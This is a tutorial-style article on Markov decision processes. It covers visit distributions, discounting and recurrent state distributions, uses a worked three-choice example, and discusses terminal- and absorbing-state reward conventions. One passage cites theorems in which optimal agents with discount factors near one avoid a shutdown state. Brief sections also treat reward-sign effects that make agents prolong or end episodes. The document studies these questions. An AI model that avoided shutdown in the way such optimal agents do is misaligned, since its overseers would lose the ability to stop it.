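# Recurrent state distributions: what optimal policies choose between as the discount factor approaches one

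## Markov decision processes, discounting and visit distributions

A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time an agent spends in each state of its environment in the long run, if it always follows the same rule of behaviour. The concept is part of the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists and ecologists use it, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems can learn to act from rewards. Recurrent state distributions matter most when an agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Such an agent collects nearly all of its reward in the states it keeps returning to, so choosing how to behave is nearly the same as choosing one of these distributions.

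### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. *Transition probabilities* give the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. *Rewards* are numbers, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step, the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to the next state.

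Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. With a low battery the robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring it one, or go and recharge. Searching then either leaves the battery low or runs it flat, each with some probability. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is -3. The process is finite because it has a finite number of states and actions, as do all the processes discussed below.

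"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the robot's chance of success depended on whether it had searched the same room an hour ago, the state would have to include that information.

In Sutton and Barto's chapter, the reward follows an action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves theorems about what optimal agents tend to do, attaches the reward to the state instead. The agent receives the same amount each time it is in a state, however it arrived and whatever it does next. The environment below, the *three-choice example*, uses the state-based convention because it makes the arithmetic shorter.

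| State | Reward at each visit | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | "stop" leads to O; "go" leads to c; "gamble" leads to O with probability 1/4 and to D with probability 3/4 |
| c | -4 | A |
| A | 2 | B |
| B | 0 | A |
| O | 0 | O |
| D | 1.2 | D |

The agent makes its only real decision at the start. "Stop" takes it to a state where it stays and receives no reward. "Go" gives a reward of −4 at c, after which the agent alternates between A and B and receives a reward of 2 at every other step. "Gamble" usually leads to a reward of 1.2 at every step and sometimes to no reward.

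O and D are *terminal states*, states in which every action leads back to the same state. Despite the name, the process doesn't stop there. Sutton and Barto also model the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself, but in their version the reward is zero from then on. Turner and colleagues' definition doesn't restrict the reward, so a terminal state can keep giving reward, as D does.

### Policies and the discount factor

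A *policy* is a rule that fixes one action for each state. Sutton and Barto's broader definition also allows a policy to choose at random, with set probabilities. The narrower definition is useful because it gives a finite process only finitely many policies. If each of six states offers three actions, for example, there are 3⁶ = 729 policies. In the three-choice example, we can treat each of c, A, B, O and D as having three actions with the same effect. The 729 policies then produce only three courses of events from the start, one for each opening choice.

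In a finite process, whatever the rewards, at least one of these fixed, non-random policies does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that are random or change over time. Such a policy is called *optimal*.

"Does at least as well" needs a measure, and simply adding up the rewards won't do. An agent in D receives 1.2 at every step without end, so its total is infinite, and it would be just as infinite at 1.3 or at 0.01. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A reward of 1 counts as γ if it arrives one step from now, as γ² after two steps and as γᵗ after t steps. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of its rewards, each discounted in this way. For γ below one the sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step, for instance, has the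 value

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 - γ),

which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only its immediate reward. As γ approaches one, it becomes more "farsighted", in Sutton and Barto's word. One of their exercises shows the effect. From one state, the agent can go left, for a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the way back, or right, for 0 on the first step and 2 on the way back. Either way, it returns after two steps and chooses again. Always going left has value 1/(1 - γ²), and always going right has value 2γ/(1 - γ²). Left is therefore better when γ is below one half, right is better when γ is above one half, and they tie at one half. The discount factor thus helps define the agent's objective, just as the rewards do.

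### Counting visits

The value of a policy is a sum of rewards over time. The same sum can be grouped by state, which is more useful.

If the agent chooses "go" in the three-choice example, we can count how often it visits each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ of a visit. It is at the start only at step 0, which counts as 1, and at c only at step 1, which counts as γ. It is at A at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, for a total of γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 - γ²), and at B one step later each time, for a total of γ³/(1 - γ²). With γ at 0.9, the four counts are 1, 0.9, about 4.26 and about 3.84. When transitions are random, each possible visit is also weighted by its probability. "Gamble" puts the agent in D from step 1 onwards with probability 3/4, so the count for D is ¾ × γ/(1 - γ), or 6.75 when γ is 0.9. The count for O is 2.25.

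The list of these counts, with a zero for every state that the policy never reaches, is the policy's *visit distribution* from that starting state. In symbols, the entry for state s is

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t. Many authors call the same thing an occupancy measure, and they usually count visits to pairs of a state and an action. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), for example, it is the "expected discounted number of visits" to such pairs. Counting pairs is necessary if the reward depends on the action as well as the state. With rewards attached to states, the shorter list is enough.

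To get from visits to value, write r(s) for the reward in state s. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all states of P(sₜ = s) × r(s), and so

value = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s) = Σₛ r(s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) = Σₛ f(s) r(s).

The middle step only changes the order of summation, which is valid because there are finitely many states and the factors γᵗ shrink fast enough for the sums to converge. The value of a policy is the sum over states of its visit distribution times the reward. For "go" at a γ of 0.9, that is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × (-4) + 4.26 × 2 + 3.84 × 0, or about 4.93.

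The formula is useful because it separates how often the agent visits each state from the rewards, which describe the goal. The visit distribution depends on the environment, the policy, the starting state and γ, but not on the rewards. For example, if D's reward were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the agent would still visit D 6.75 discounted times after a gamble, so the value of gambling would be 6.75 × 0.5, or about 3.4. "Go", at 4.93, would now be the better choice.

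It follows that an agent with a fixed start and a fixed γ faces a finite list of vectors, one for each policy, some of them repeated. In the three-choice example the list has three different entries:

- stop: start 1, O γ/(1 - γ)
- go: start 1, c γ, A γ²/(1 - γ²), B γ³/(1 - γ²)
- gamble: start 1, O ¼ × γ/(1 - γ), D ¾ × γ/(1 - γ)

An optimal policy is one whose vector has the largest dot product with the rewards, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a vector from the list. Turner and colleagues build their theory on this list and compare how many of its vectors an agent can reach from different states. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution. One can still recover a policy from its visits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) explains that the probability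 of an action in a state is the number of visits to that state-action pair divided by the number of visits to the state.

Random choice adds new vectors, but it doesn't raise the highest value the agent can achieve. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between "go" and "gamble" gets the vector halfway between theirs. Its value is also halfway between theirs, so it can't exceed the larger one.

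### Making discount factors comparable

The entries of a visit distribution always add up to 1/(1 - γ). The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the probabilities for step t sum to one and that step contributes γᵗ to the total. At a γ of 0.9, the entries for "go" (1, 0.9, 4.26 and 3.84) and those for "gamble" (1, 2.25 and 6.75) both add up to 10. Policies therefore differ only in how they divide the same total among states. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes the agent's choice, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount, that constant times 1/(1 - γ).

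The total discounted visit count, 1/(1 - γ), is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so visit counts and values at different discount factors are not directly comparable. Multiplying by 1 - γ removes this difference in scale and turns the visit counts into the *normalised visit distribution*, whose entries sum to one for every γ. If the process ends with probability 1 - γ after every step, a state's normalised entry is the probability that the agent is in that state when the process ends.

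Values change in the same way. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) describes the value times (1 - γ) as a weighted average of the rewards along the way, with earlier rewards weighted more. This normalised value is in units of reward per step. A reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, but a normalised value of 1 in both cases.

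Rescaling does not change the agent's choice, because at any one discount factor it multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number, (1 - γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Turner and colleagues prove a slightly stronger fact that they use later: if a vector is the unique best choice for some rewards, it remains so after all the vectors on the list are multiplied by the same positive number, and even after the same vector is added to each of them.

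Here are the normalised visits for "go" at two discount factors.

| State | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| c | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| A | 0.426 | 0.493 |
| B | 0.384 | 0.488 |

The start and c make up a shrinking share of the total count, while the shares of A and B move towards equality. The raw counts would obscure this pattern, because the count for c rises, from 0.9 to 0.99. As γ approaches one, the shares converge to fixed limits, which are the policy's recurrent state distribution.

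The values of the three choices follow from the vectors. "Stop" is worth 0 at any discount factor, "go" is worth -4γ + 2γ²/(1 - γ²), and "gamble" is worth 0.9γ/(1 - γ). The 0.9 is the average reward per step after a gamble, which is three quarters of 1.2.

| Choice | Value at γ = 0.9 | Normalised | Value at γ = 0.99 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go | 4.93 | 0.493 | 94.5 | 0.945 |
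| gamble | 8.1 | 0.81 | 89.1 | 0.891 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the best choice is to gamble, by a wide margin, but at 0.99 it is to go. The environment and the rewards are the same in both cases.

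## Cycles and terminal states in deterministic environments

The visit shares for "go" approach fixed limits because the agent ends up looping between A and B. An environment is *deterministic* if each action in each state has exactly one possible outcome. In a finite deterministic environment, every policy leads into some loop, and that loop alone determines the policy's recurrent state distribution. The three-choice example is deterministic except for "gamble", which involves chance and so needs a more general version of the argument.

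### Every policy ends in a cycle

Suppose the environment has N states. From step 0 to step N the agent makes N + 1 visits, so it must visit at least one state twice. Under a fixed policy, an agent that returns to a state takes the same action as before and arrives in the same next state, so it repeats the steps between the two visits forever.

So every policy produces a path followed by a cycle. If the agent takes k steps to reach the cycle and the cycle contains n states, then k + n is at most N, because the states on the path and in the cycle are all different. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state this as the first lemma of *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an earlier version of their paper that covers only deterministic environments. Their one-line proof uses the pigeonhole principle, because with only N states, any sequence of N + 1 states must include a repeat.

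"Go" has k = 2 and n = 2, because the agent passes through the start and c before it reaches A. "Stop" has k = 1 and n = 1. An agent that begins in A has k = 0, since it is already on its cycle.

The argument requires a finite number of states, because on an endless line of states an agent could keep walking in one direction and never revisit a state. It also requires a policy that stays the same over time, which rules out behaviour with no long-run distribution. For example, if an agent can stay or switch in each of two states, X and Y, it could spend 1 step in X, then 2 in Y, 4 in X, 8 in Y, and so on. The share of time it has spent in X would then keep swinging between about one third and about two thirds.

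### The limit, by geometric series

Number the states of the cycle from 0 to n - 1, in the order in which the agent first reaches them. The agent visits state j at step k + j and then again every n steps. Its discounted visits to that state are

γ^(k+j) + γ^(k+j+n) + γ^(k+j+2n) + … = γ^(k+j) / (1 - γⁿ).

This is the same kind of sum as 1 + γ + γ² + …, except that each term is γⁿ times the one before it. Multiplying by 1 - γ gives the normalised weight of state j:

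(1 - γ) γ^(k+j) / (1 - γⁿ).

As γ approaches one, both 1 - γ and 1 - γⁿ shrink to zero, so the limit isn't obvious from this form. However, 1 - γⁿ has 1 - γ as a factor:

1 - γⁿ = (1 - γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

Cancelling the common factor leaves

γ^(k+j) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

As the discount factor approaches 1, the numerator tends to 1, and the denominator tends to n because it is a sum of n terms that each tend to 1. The weight of each state in the cycle therefore tends to 1/n, whatever j and k are.

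The agent visits each state on the path only once. The state it occupies at step i has the normalised weight (1 - γ)γⁱ, which tends to zero. Together the k states on the path have the weight

(1 - γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = 1 - γᵏ.

The second bracket contains k terms, none of them larger than 1, so the weight outside the cycle is at most k(1 - γ).

In a deterministic environment, a policy's recurrent state distribution from a given start is 1/n on each of the n states in the cycle it reaches and zero everywhere else. The formulas and numbers for "go" are below.

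| State | Normalised weight | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 - γ | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |
| c | (1 - γ)γ | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A | γ²/(1 + γ) | 0.426 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 1/2 |
| B | γ³/(1 + γ) | 0.384 | 0.488 | 0.499 | 1/2 |

The path has 0.19 of the weight at a discount factor of 0.9, where the bound is 0.2, and 0.0199 at 0.99, where the bound is 0.02.

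When γ is below one, the weights within the cycle are also slightly uneven. A has more weight than B because the agent reaches A first and earlier visits count for more. In a cycle of n states, the state where the agent enters has the largest weight, and the last state has γⁿ⁻¹ times that weight.

Both departures from the limit shrink roughly in proportion to 1 - γ, but they grow with the length of the path and the size of the cycle. If an agent needs 50 steps to reach its cycle, the path has about 40 per cent of the normalised weight at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 5 per cent at 0.999.

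For the unevenness within a cycle, Turner and colleagues derive a bound by comparing two agents that follow the same policy around the same cycle but start at different points. The difference between their visit distributions is largest when one starts half a cycle ahead of the other. We can measure the difference as the share of normalised visits that one would have to move between states to turn one distribution into the other. This share is at most

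(1 - γ^(n/2)) / (1 + γ^(n/2)).

The gap from the limit for a two-state cycle is about 5 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9 and half a per cent at 0.99. For a cycle of a hundred states, it is about 25 per cent at 0.99 and falls to 2.5 per cent only at 0.999. A discount factor of 0.99 is therefore very close to the limit in the three-choice example but far from it in an environment with long cycles.

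### What drops out in the limit

The weights 1/n depend only on which states belong to the cycle, not on the length of the path to it, the rewards along that path, or where the agent enters the cycle.

The reward of -4 at c adds -4(1 - γ)γ to the normalised value of "go". This term is -0.36 at a discount factor of 0.9, -0.04 at 0.99 and -0.004 at 0.999. At these discount factors, the normalised value of "go" rises from 0.493 to 0.945 to 0.995, and its limit is 1, the mean of the rewards at A and B. If the reward at c were -400, the limit would be the same, but the discount factor would have to be much closer to one before the normalised value came near it.

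A negative reward that disappears in the limit can still affect which route the agent takes. Suppose a second route led from the start to A through a state c′ with a reward of 0 instead of -4. The two routes would take equally long and lead to the same recurrent state distribution. The total discounted reward along the second route would be higher by 4γ, so an agent with any discount factor between zero and one would take it. This difference is nearly 4 when γ is close to one, but it disappears from the distributions in the limit because normalising divides it by a total visit count that grows without limit.

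The order of the states within a cycle also doesn't affect its recurrent state distribution. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A has the same distribution as one from A to C to B and back to A, with one third on each state.

For example, suppose an environment has four states and the agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is. There are 4⁴ = 256 policies, but many differ only in what the agent would do in states it never reaches. From a given start, there are 49 different trajectories, which end in 24 different cycles. Some of these cycles visit the same states in a different order, so there are only 15 recurrent state distributions, one for each non-empty set of states.

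Most environments allow fewer moves than this, and in these the list depends on where the agent starts. In the three-choice example, an agent at the start state can reach O or the cycle of A and B, but an agent at O can reach only O.

### One-state cycles and terminal states

The shortest cycle has one state. Turner and colleagues distinguish between states where the agent can stay forever and states where it has to. A state is a *one-state cycle* if at least one action leads back to it, and terminal if every action does. All terminal states are therefore one-state cycles, but most one-state cycles are not terminal. For example, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room is in a one-state cycle, but it can also drive away.

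The small environment that Turner and colleagues use as their running example contains both cycles and a terminal state. In one of its states, the agent can stay put or alternate with a neighbouring state. If it stays, its visit distribution has 1/(1 - γ) on that state. If it alternates, the distribution has 1/(1 - γ²) on that state and γ/(1 - γ²) on the neighbour. Multiplied by 1 - γ, these distributions approach a weight of 1 on the single state and a weight of one half on each of the two states as γ approaches one. From the terminal state, every policy gives the same visit distribution. From the starting state, the agent can reach six recurrent state distributions. Four put all the weight on a single state, one of them on the terminal state, and the other two split it evenly between two states.

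An agent that stays in one state forever has a recurrent state distribution with weight 1 on that state, whether it stays by choice or because the state is terminal. The two cases differ in which distributions remain available from that state. A terminal state allows only this one, but an agent that chooses to stay in a one-state cycle may still have many others available.

Models often represent the end of a game or the shutdown of a machine as a terminal state. Turner and colleagues do this for Pac-Man. In their model, when a ghost catches the player, the player enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the screen and never changes. The final configuration depends on how the game went, so there are many such states, and each is a separate long-run outcome.

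This treatment gives terminal states no special status. In the three-choice example, "stop" puts a normalised weight of γ on O, and this weight approaches one as γ does. O's reward counts at every step after the agent arrives, as the rewards of A and B do for an agent that goes round the cycle. If O had the highest reward in the environment, an optimal agent with a discount factor near one would go to O and stay there. If the agent could get more reward elsewhere, it would avoid O. The theorems of Turner and colleagues on avoiding shutdown depend on treating a terminal state as one option among others.

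It makes much more sense for an agent to keep collecting reward after someone switches it off if we read the reward as a score for a lasting condition of the world. If the goal is a quiet building, a building where the cleaning robot is switched off for good may score as well as any other, and there's no reason to stop scoring it because the robot no longer moves.

### Endings with zero reward

Much of reinforcement learning uses a different convention, in which reward stops when a task ends. A task with a natural end, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, is *episodic*, and each attempt at it is an *episode*. A *continuing* task, such as running a chemical plant, has no natural end.

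In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto use one formula for episodic and continuing tasks by treating the end of an episode as entry into a terminal state with zero reward, which they call an *absorbing state*. An episode with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …. The added zeros don't change the total, which is 3 without discounting and 1 + γ + γ² with it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise defines a terminal or absorbing state as one that "transitions to itself with 0 reward".

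O in the three-choice example also has a reward of 0, but a designer can change that number, whereas under the convention the reward is always 0.

The convention also lets a designer represent every ending with a single state. Sutton and Barto suggest this for games, with the reward for winning or losing given on entry to that state. This works well with a discount factor below one, but in the limit a reward received only once drops out, like the -4 at c. A win worth 1, a loss worth -1 and a draw worth 0 would all lead to the same recurrent state distribution and the same normalised value of zero. To distinguish them in the limit, a designer has to give each outcome its own terminal state and its own lasting reward.

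Similarly, *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that modeling an episodic task as an endless process with an imaginary absorbing state can make the steady states "degenerated", because every policy that reaches the absorbing state has all its long-run weight there. The paper instead joins the episodes into one endless process, so that the end of each episode leads to the start of the next.

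White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, works out such a formulation on a chain of three states. The agent starts in the first state, each step gives a reward of -1, and the episode ends when the agent steps right from the third state. The classical version sends the agent to an absorbing state with zero reward. White instead sends it back to the first state and sets the discount factor for that step to zero, so nothing after it counts towards the value. An agent that always steps right gets a return of -3 in both versions.

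The two versions of the chain have different long-run state distributions. With an absorbing state, all the probability ends up outside the chain, however long the agent took to get there. With White's return to the start, an agent that always steps right cycles through three states and spends a third of its time in each. An agent that takes longer to finish an episode has a different distribution, so the long-run distribution now depends on how the agent behaves during an episode.

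White also explains why the zero discount has to be assigned to the step rather than to a state. If it were assigned to the first state, an agent that stepped left from the second state back to the first would seem to have finished the task with a penalty of only 1.

Joining episodes together changes what a long-run average measures. Suppose one kind of episode gives a reward of 1 in two steps, and another gives a reward of 3 in ten steps. The short one gives 0.5 per step and the long one 0.3, so an agent that maximises its reward per step picks the short one, even though the long one gives three times as much per episode. White's zero discount preserves the comparison per episode, because it cuts off each episode's value at its end. The recurrent state distribution alone gives the comparison per step.

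### Why the convention matters

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, but the choice can change if one state's reward stays fixed. The absorbing state's reward always stays fixed under the convention that sets it to zero.

In this version of the three-choice example, O is the end of the task, D is a situation in which the agent keeps working, and the rewards are 2 lower than before. The table gives the long-run average reward per step, which for "gamble" is a quarter of O's reward plus three quarters of D's.

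| Choice | Original rewards | 2 less in every state | 2 less in every state except O |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0 | -2 | 0 |
| go | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| gamble | 0.9 | -1.1 | -0.6 |

Subtracting 2 from the reward in every state lowers all three averages by 2, so "go" is still best. If the subtraction leaves O's reward at 0, "stop" becomes best and "go" falls from first place to last, although the environment is the same. Subtracting 2 everywhere except at O has the same effect on the agent's choice as raising O's reward from 0 to 2 and leaving the other rewards alone, though the designer may have thought of it as a harmless change of scale.

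Smaller subtractions can also change which action is best. If the designer subtracts an amount x from every reward except O's, "stop" is worth 0, "go" is worth 1 - x and "gamble" is worth 0.9 - 0.75x. "Go" is best when x is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 1.2, "gamble" is best because its one-in-four chance of ending the task reduces the expected loss from x to 0.75x. Above 1.2, "stop" is best.

Sutton and Barto set the general question as a pair of exercises, one on a continuing task and one on an episodic task such as running a maze. A common reward for a maze is -1 at every step until the agent escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. Adding 1 to every reward before the exit removes any reason to leave, since the agent then gets zero both inside and outside the maze. Adding 2 gives it 1 for every step it stays inside, so the best policy is never to leave. If the exit were an ordinary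 terminal state whose reward also rose by 2, the agent would get 2 per step there, still 1 more than in the maze.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that two definitions of death are equivalent for an idealised agent that maximises expected future reward. In the first, the environment stops sending the agent any observations or rewards. In the second, the agent enters a death-state that it can never leave and that has a reward of 0. An agent whose model of the world allows for observations to stop therefore behaves as though death had a reward of 0, even if nobody specified that reward.

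An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. Suppose the agent knows its environment and at least one available action has a nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, that action's value is positive, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that lets the agent survive has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [-1, 0] is enough to turn one kind of agent into the other. The proofs cover only idealised agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave this way.

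According to *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment's rewards would not change its behaviour if every reward went down by 1. In the proofs of Martin and colleagues, an agent with perfect knowledge does change its behaviour. The two claims are compatible if the first concerns environments in which the agent is certain to receive a reward at every step. The shift then lowers every policy's discounted return by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. If some actions can end the sequence early, the amount depends on the policy, and even an agent that knows the environment perfectly may change its behaviour.

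The same problem has arisen in practice in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. One method, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and turns the classifier's score into a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two opposite failures. If the reward is always positive, the agent tends to prolong the episode even when its task is to finish something, which the paper calls "survival bias". If the reward is the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1, it is never positive, and the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can, which is "termination bias". Both happen because the terminal state has an implicit reward of 0, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one.

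The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) contains two tiny environments for detecting a bias towards ending episodes early or late. In each, the agent can go back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode early. All rewards are 1 in one environment and -1 in the other. A program biased towards early endings does well where the rewards are -1 and poorly where they are 1, and a program with the opposite bias does the reverse. Running only one of the two tests could therefore make a biased program look better than it is.

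*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the absorbing state in the same way as for any other state. If that reward is r, the value from the final step onwards is the last ordinary reward plus γr/(1 - γ), the discounted return from staying in the absorbing state for ever. The researchers found that using this formula directly was much less stable than building up the same value step by step. They give no reason in that passage, but the size of the multiplier γ/(1 - γ) may play a part. At a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies any error in r by 99.

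Learning r removes the fixed zero, but every ending still leads to the same absorbing state. *Addressing reward bias* points out that an agent can often end an episode in several ways, only some of which complete the task. A robot would then keep receiving r whether it had put a cup on the shelf or dropped it. With separate terminal states, as in the Pac-Man example, the two endings could have different rewards.

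## Recurrent classes in environments with chance

A cycle fully describes a policy's long-run behaviour only when every action has one possible outcome. An agent that gambles in the three-choice example ends up in O or D, depending on chance. An agent on a loop with random delays never settles into a fixed order of states.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a recurrent state distribution as the limit of a policy's normalised visit distribution from a given start s as γ approaches one. This definition, which they credit to Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, does not involve cycles. The limits for all policies form a finite set, RSD(s).

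In a deterministic environment, this gives 1/n on each state of an n-state cycle, as before. When transitions involve chance, we can't use the geometric series behind that result, so we need another reason to think the limit exists.

### Why the limit always exists

A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so the agent moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. A process like this is a *Markov chain*. We can write its probabilities in a square table P, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an agent in state i will be in state j one step later. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves by induction that the table multiplied by itself t times, Pᵗ, gives the probabilities for t steps later. The visit distribution from s is therefore row s of the sum

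I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …,

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Neyman also shows that this sum is the inverse of I - γP. If we multiply the terms up to γⁿPⁿ by I - γP, everything cancels except I - γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹, and the last part shrinks to zero.

Each entry of the inverse is a ratio of two determinants, which here are polynomials in γ. Under "go", the entry for A is γ²/(1 - γ²). As γ approaches one, a ratio of polynomials either approaches a finite number or grows without limit. A normalised visit share is such a ratio and always lies between 0 and 1, so it approaches a finite number. Neyman uses this argument for the normalised value of a policy. It also covers visit shares, since a state's share is the normalised value when that state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The shares sum to one for every γ below one, so their limits do too.

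This proves that the limit exists but doesn't show what it looks like. To describe it, we have to divide the states into those the agent eventually leaves for good and those it doesn't.

### Transient states and recurrent classes

Under a fixed policy, a *recurrent class* is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. The remaining states are *transient*. The policy that gambles at the start of the three-choice example has three recurrent classes, {O}, {D} and {A, B}, and two transient states, the start and c. The class {A, B} is included even though an agent at the start never reaches it, because the policy also fixes what the agent would do in A and B. A state can be transient under one policy and recurrent under another. For example, if an agent can stay in a room or leave it for good, the room is recurrent under a policy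 that stays and transient under one that leaves.

From every state i, the agent can reach at least one recurrent class. Among the states it can reach from i, including i itself, let j be one from which it can reach the fewest states. If the agent can reach a state k from j, then it can reach from j every state that it can reach from k. By the choice of j, it can reach at least as many states from k as from j, so it can reach the same states from both, including j. The states that the agent can reach from j therefore form a recurrent class.

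With N states in total, the agent needs at most N steps to have some positive chance of entering a recurrent class. Let p be the smallest such chance over all transient starting states. The probability that the agent is still outside every recurrent class is at most 1 - p after N steps, at most (1 - p)² after 2N steps, and so on. The expected number of steps that it spends in transient states is therefore at most

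N(1 + (1 - p) + (1 - p)² + …) = N/p.

This number doesn't depend on γ, so the normalised weight on transient states is at most (1 - γ)N/p, which tends to zero as γ approaches one. In a deterministic environment, the corresponding bound was k(1 - γ) for a path of k steps.

Even a tiny chance of leaving a set of states for good makes those states transient. Suppose that in the three-choice example, the agent had a 0.001 probability of moving from D to O at each step. D would then be transient, and the recurrent state distribution of "gamble" would have all its weight on O. The average reward of "gamble" would fall from 0.9 to 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, its normalised value would only fall from 0.891 to 0.811, because most of the discounted weight is on steps before the agent would typically leave D.

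*Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes* contains a two-state example of the same jump. At each step, the agent switches to the other state with probability ε/2 and otherwise stays. For any positive ε, the agent spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. At ε = 0, it stays where it started forever. The two states form one recurrent class when ε is positive and two when ε is zero, so the long-run distribution changes abruptly at zero even though the one-step probabilities change smoothly.

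### Shares within a class

Every visit to a state is either the agent's starting position or an arrival from wherever it was one step earlier. If d(j) is the normalised visit share of state j, then

d(j) = (1 - γ) × (1 if j is the start, otherwise 0) + γ Σᵢ d(i) P(i, j).

As γ approaches one, the first term vanishes and leaves

d(j) = Σᵢ d(i) P(i, j).

So each state's long-run share equals the total share flowing into it. A distribution with this property is *stationary*. If the agent's position follows a stationary distribution now, it will follow the same distribution at the next step.

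A single recurrent class has only one stationary distribution. If μ and ν are both stationary distributions of the class, we can subtract from μ the largest multiple of ν that leaves no entry negative. The remainder still satisfies the balance equations and is zero in at least one state. That state receives no flow, so the remainder is also zero in every state that leads to it in one step, and in the states that lead to those. Every state in the class can reach it, so the remainder is zero everywhere. Therefore μ is a multiple of ν, and the two are equal because each sums to one. Once the agent is inside a class, its long-run shares don't depend on where it entered.

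To see the effect of chance, suppose that moves between A and B sometimes fail. In A, the agent gets through to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays. In B, it gets through to A with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays. The flow from A to B has to match the flow back, so

0.4 × d(A) = 0.7 × d(B).

With shares that sum to one, the solution is 7/11 for A and 4/11 for B, or about 0.64 and 0.36. The average lengths of stay give the same ratio of 7 to 4, since the agent stays in A for 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps on average and in B for 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 steps.

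The reliable loop gives each state a share of one half and has an average reward of 1. The unreliable loop has an average reward of 14/11, or about 1.27, because the delays keep the agent in the rewarded state longer. Chance can therefore produce unequal shares, unlike a deterministic cycle, which always gives its states equal shares.

### The chance of ending up in each class

An agent that starts in a transient state may have several recurrent classes ahead of it. Suppose it enters class C at step T, in state j. From then on, its visits are those of an agent that starts in j, except that the delay multiplies them by γᵀ. T is random, but it is finite with probability one, so γᵀ tends to one as γ does, and the delay drops out. The long-run share of a state k in class C is therefore

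(probability of ending up in C) × (share of k in the stationary distribution of C).

For "gamble", each class is a single state with a share of 1, so the recurrent state distribution has 1/4 on O and 3/4 on D. If an action instead led to O or to the unreliable A–B loop with probability 1/2 each, the distribution would have 1/2 on O, 7/22 on A and 4/22 on B.

When an agent can pass through the same transient state several times, we can find the probabilities of where it ends up by solving equations. Suppose the gamble leaves the agent at the start half of the time, and it then gambles again. The other outcomes are O with probability 1/8 and D with probability 3/8. If x is the probability of ending up in D, then x = 3/8 + x/2, so x = 3/4. The agent now needs two attempts on average, but the recurrent state distribution is the same as for the original gamble.

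An agent that gambles spends all its time in either O or D, and 3/4 is the expected share of time in D. But in a single run on the unreliable loop, the share of time in A does approach 7/11. Both kinds of situation can produce the same distribution. For example, a loop that leaves O with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.1 at each step also has shares of 1/4 and 3/4. In the limit, an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer either the gamble or this loop, though a person who can choose only once might well prefer the loop.

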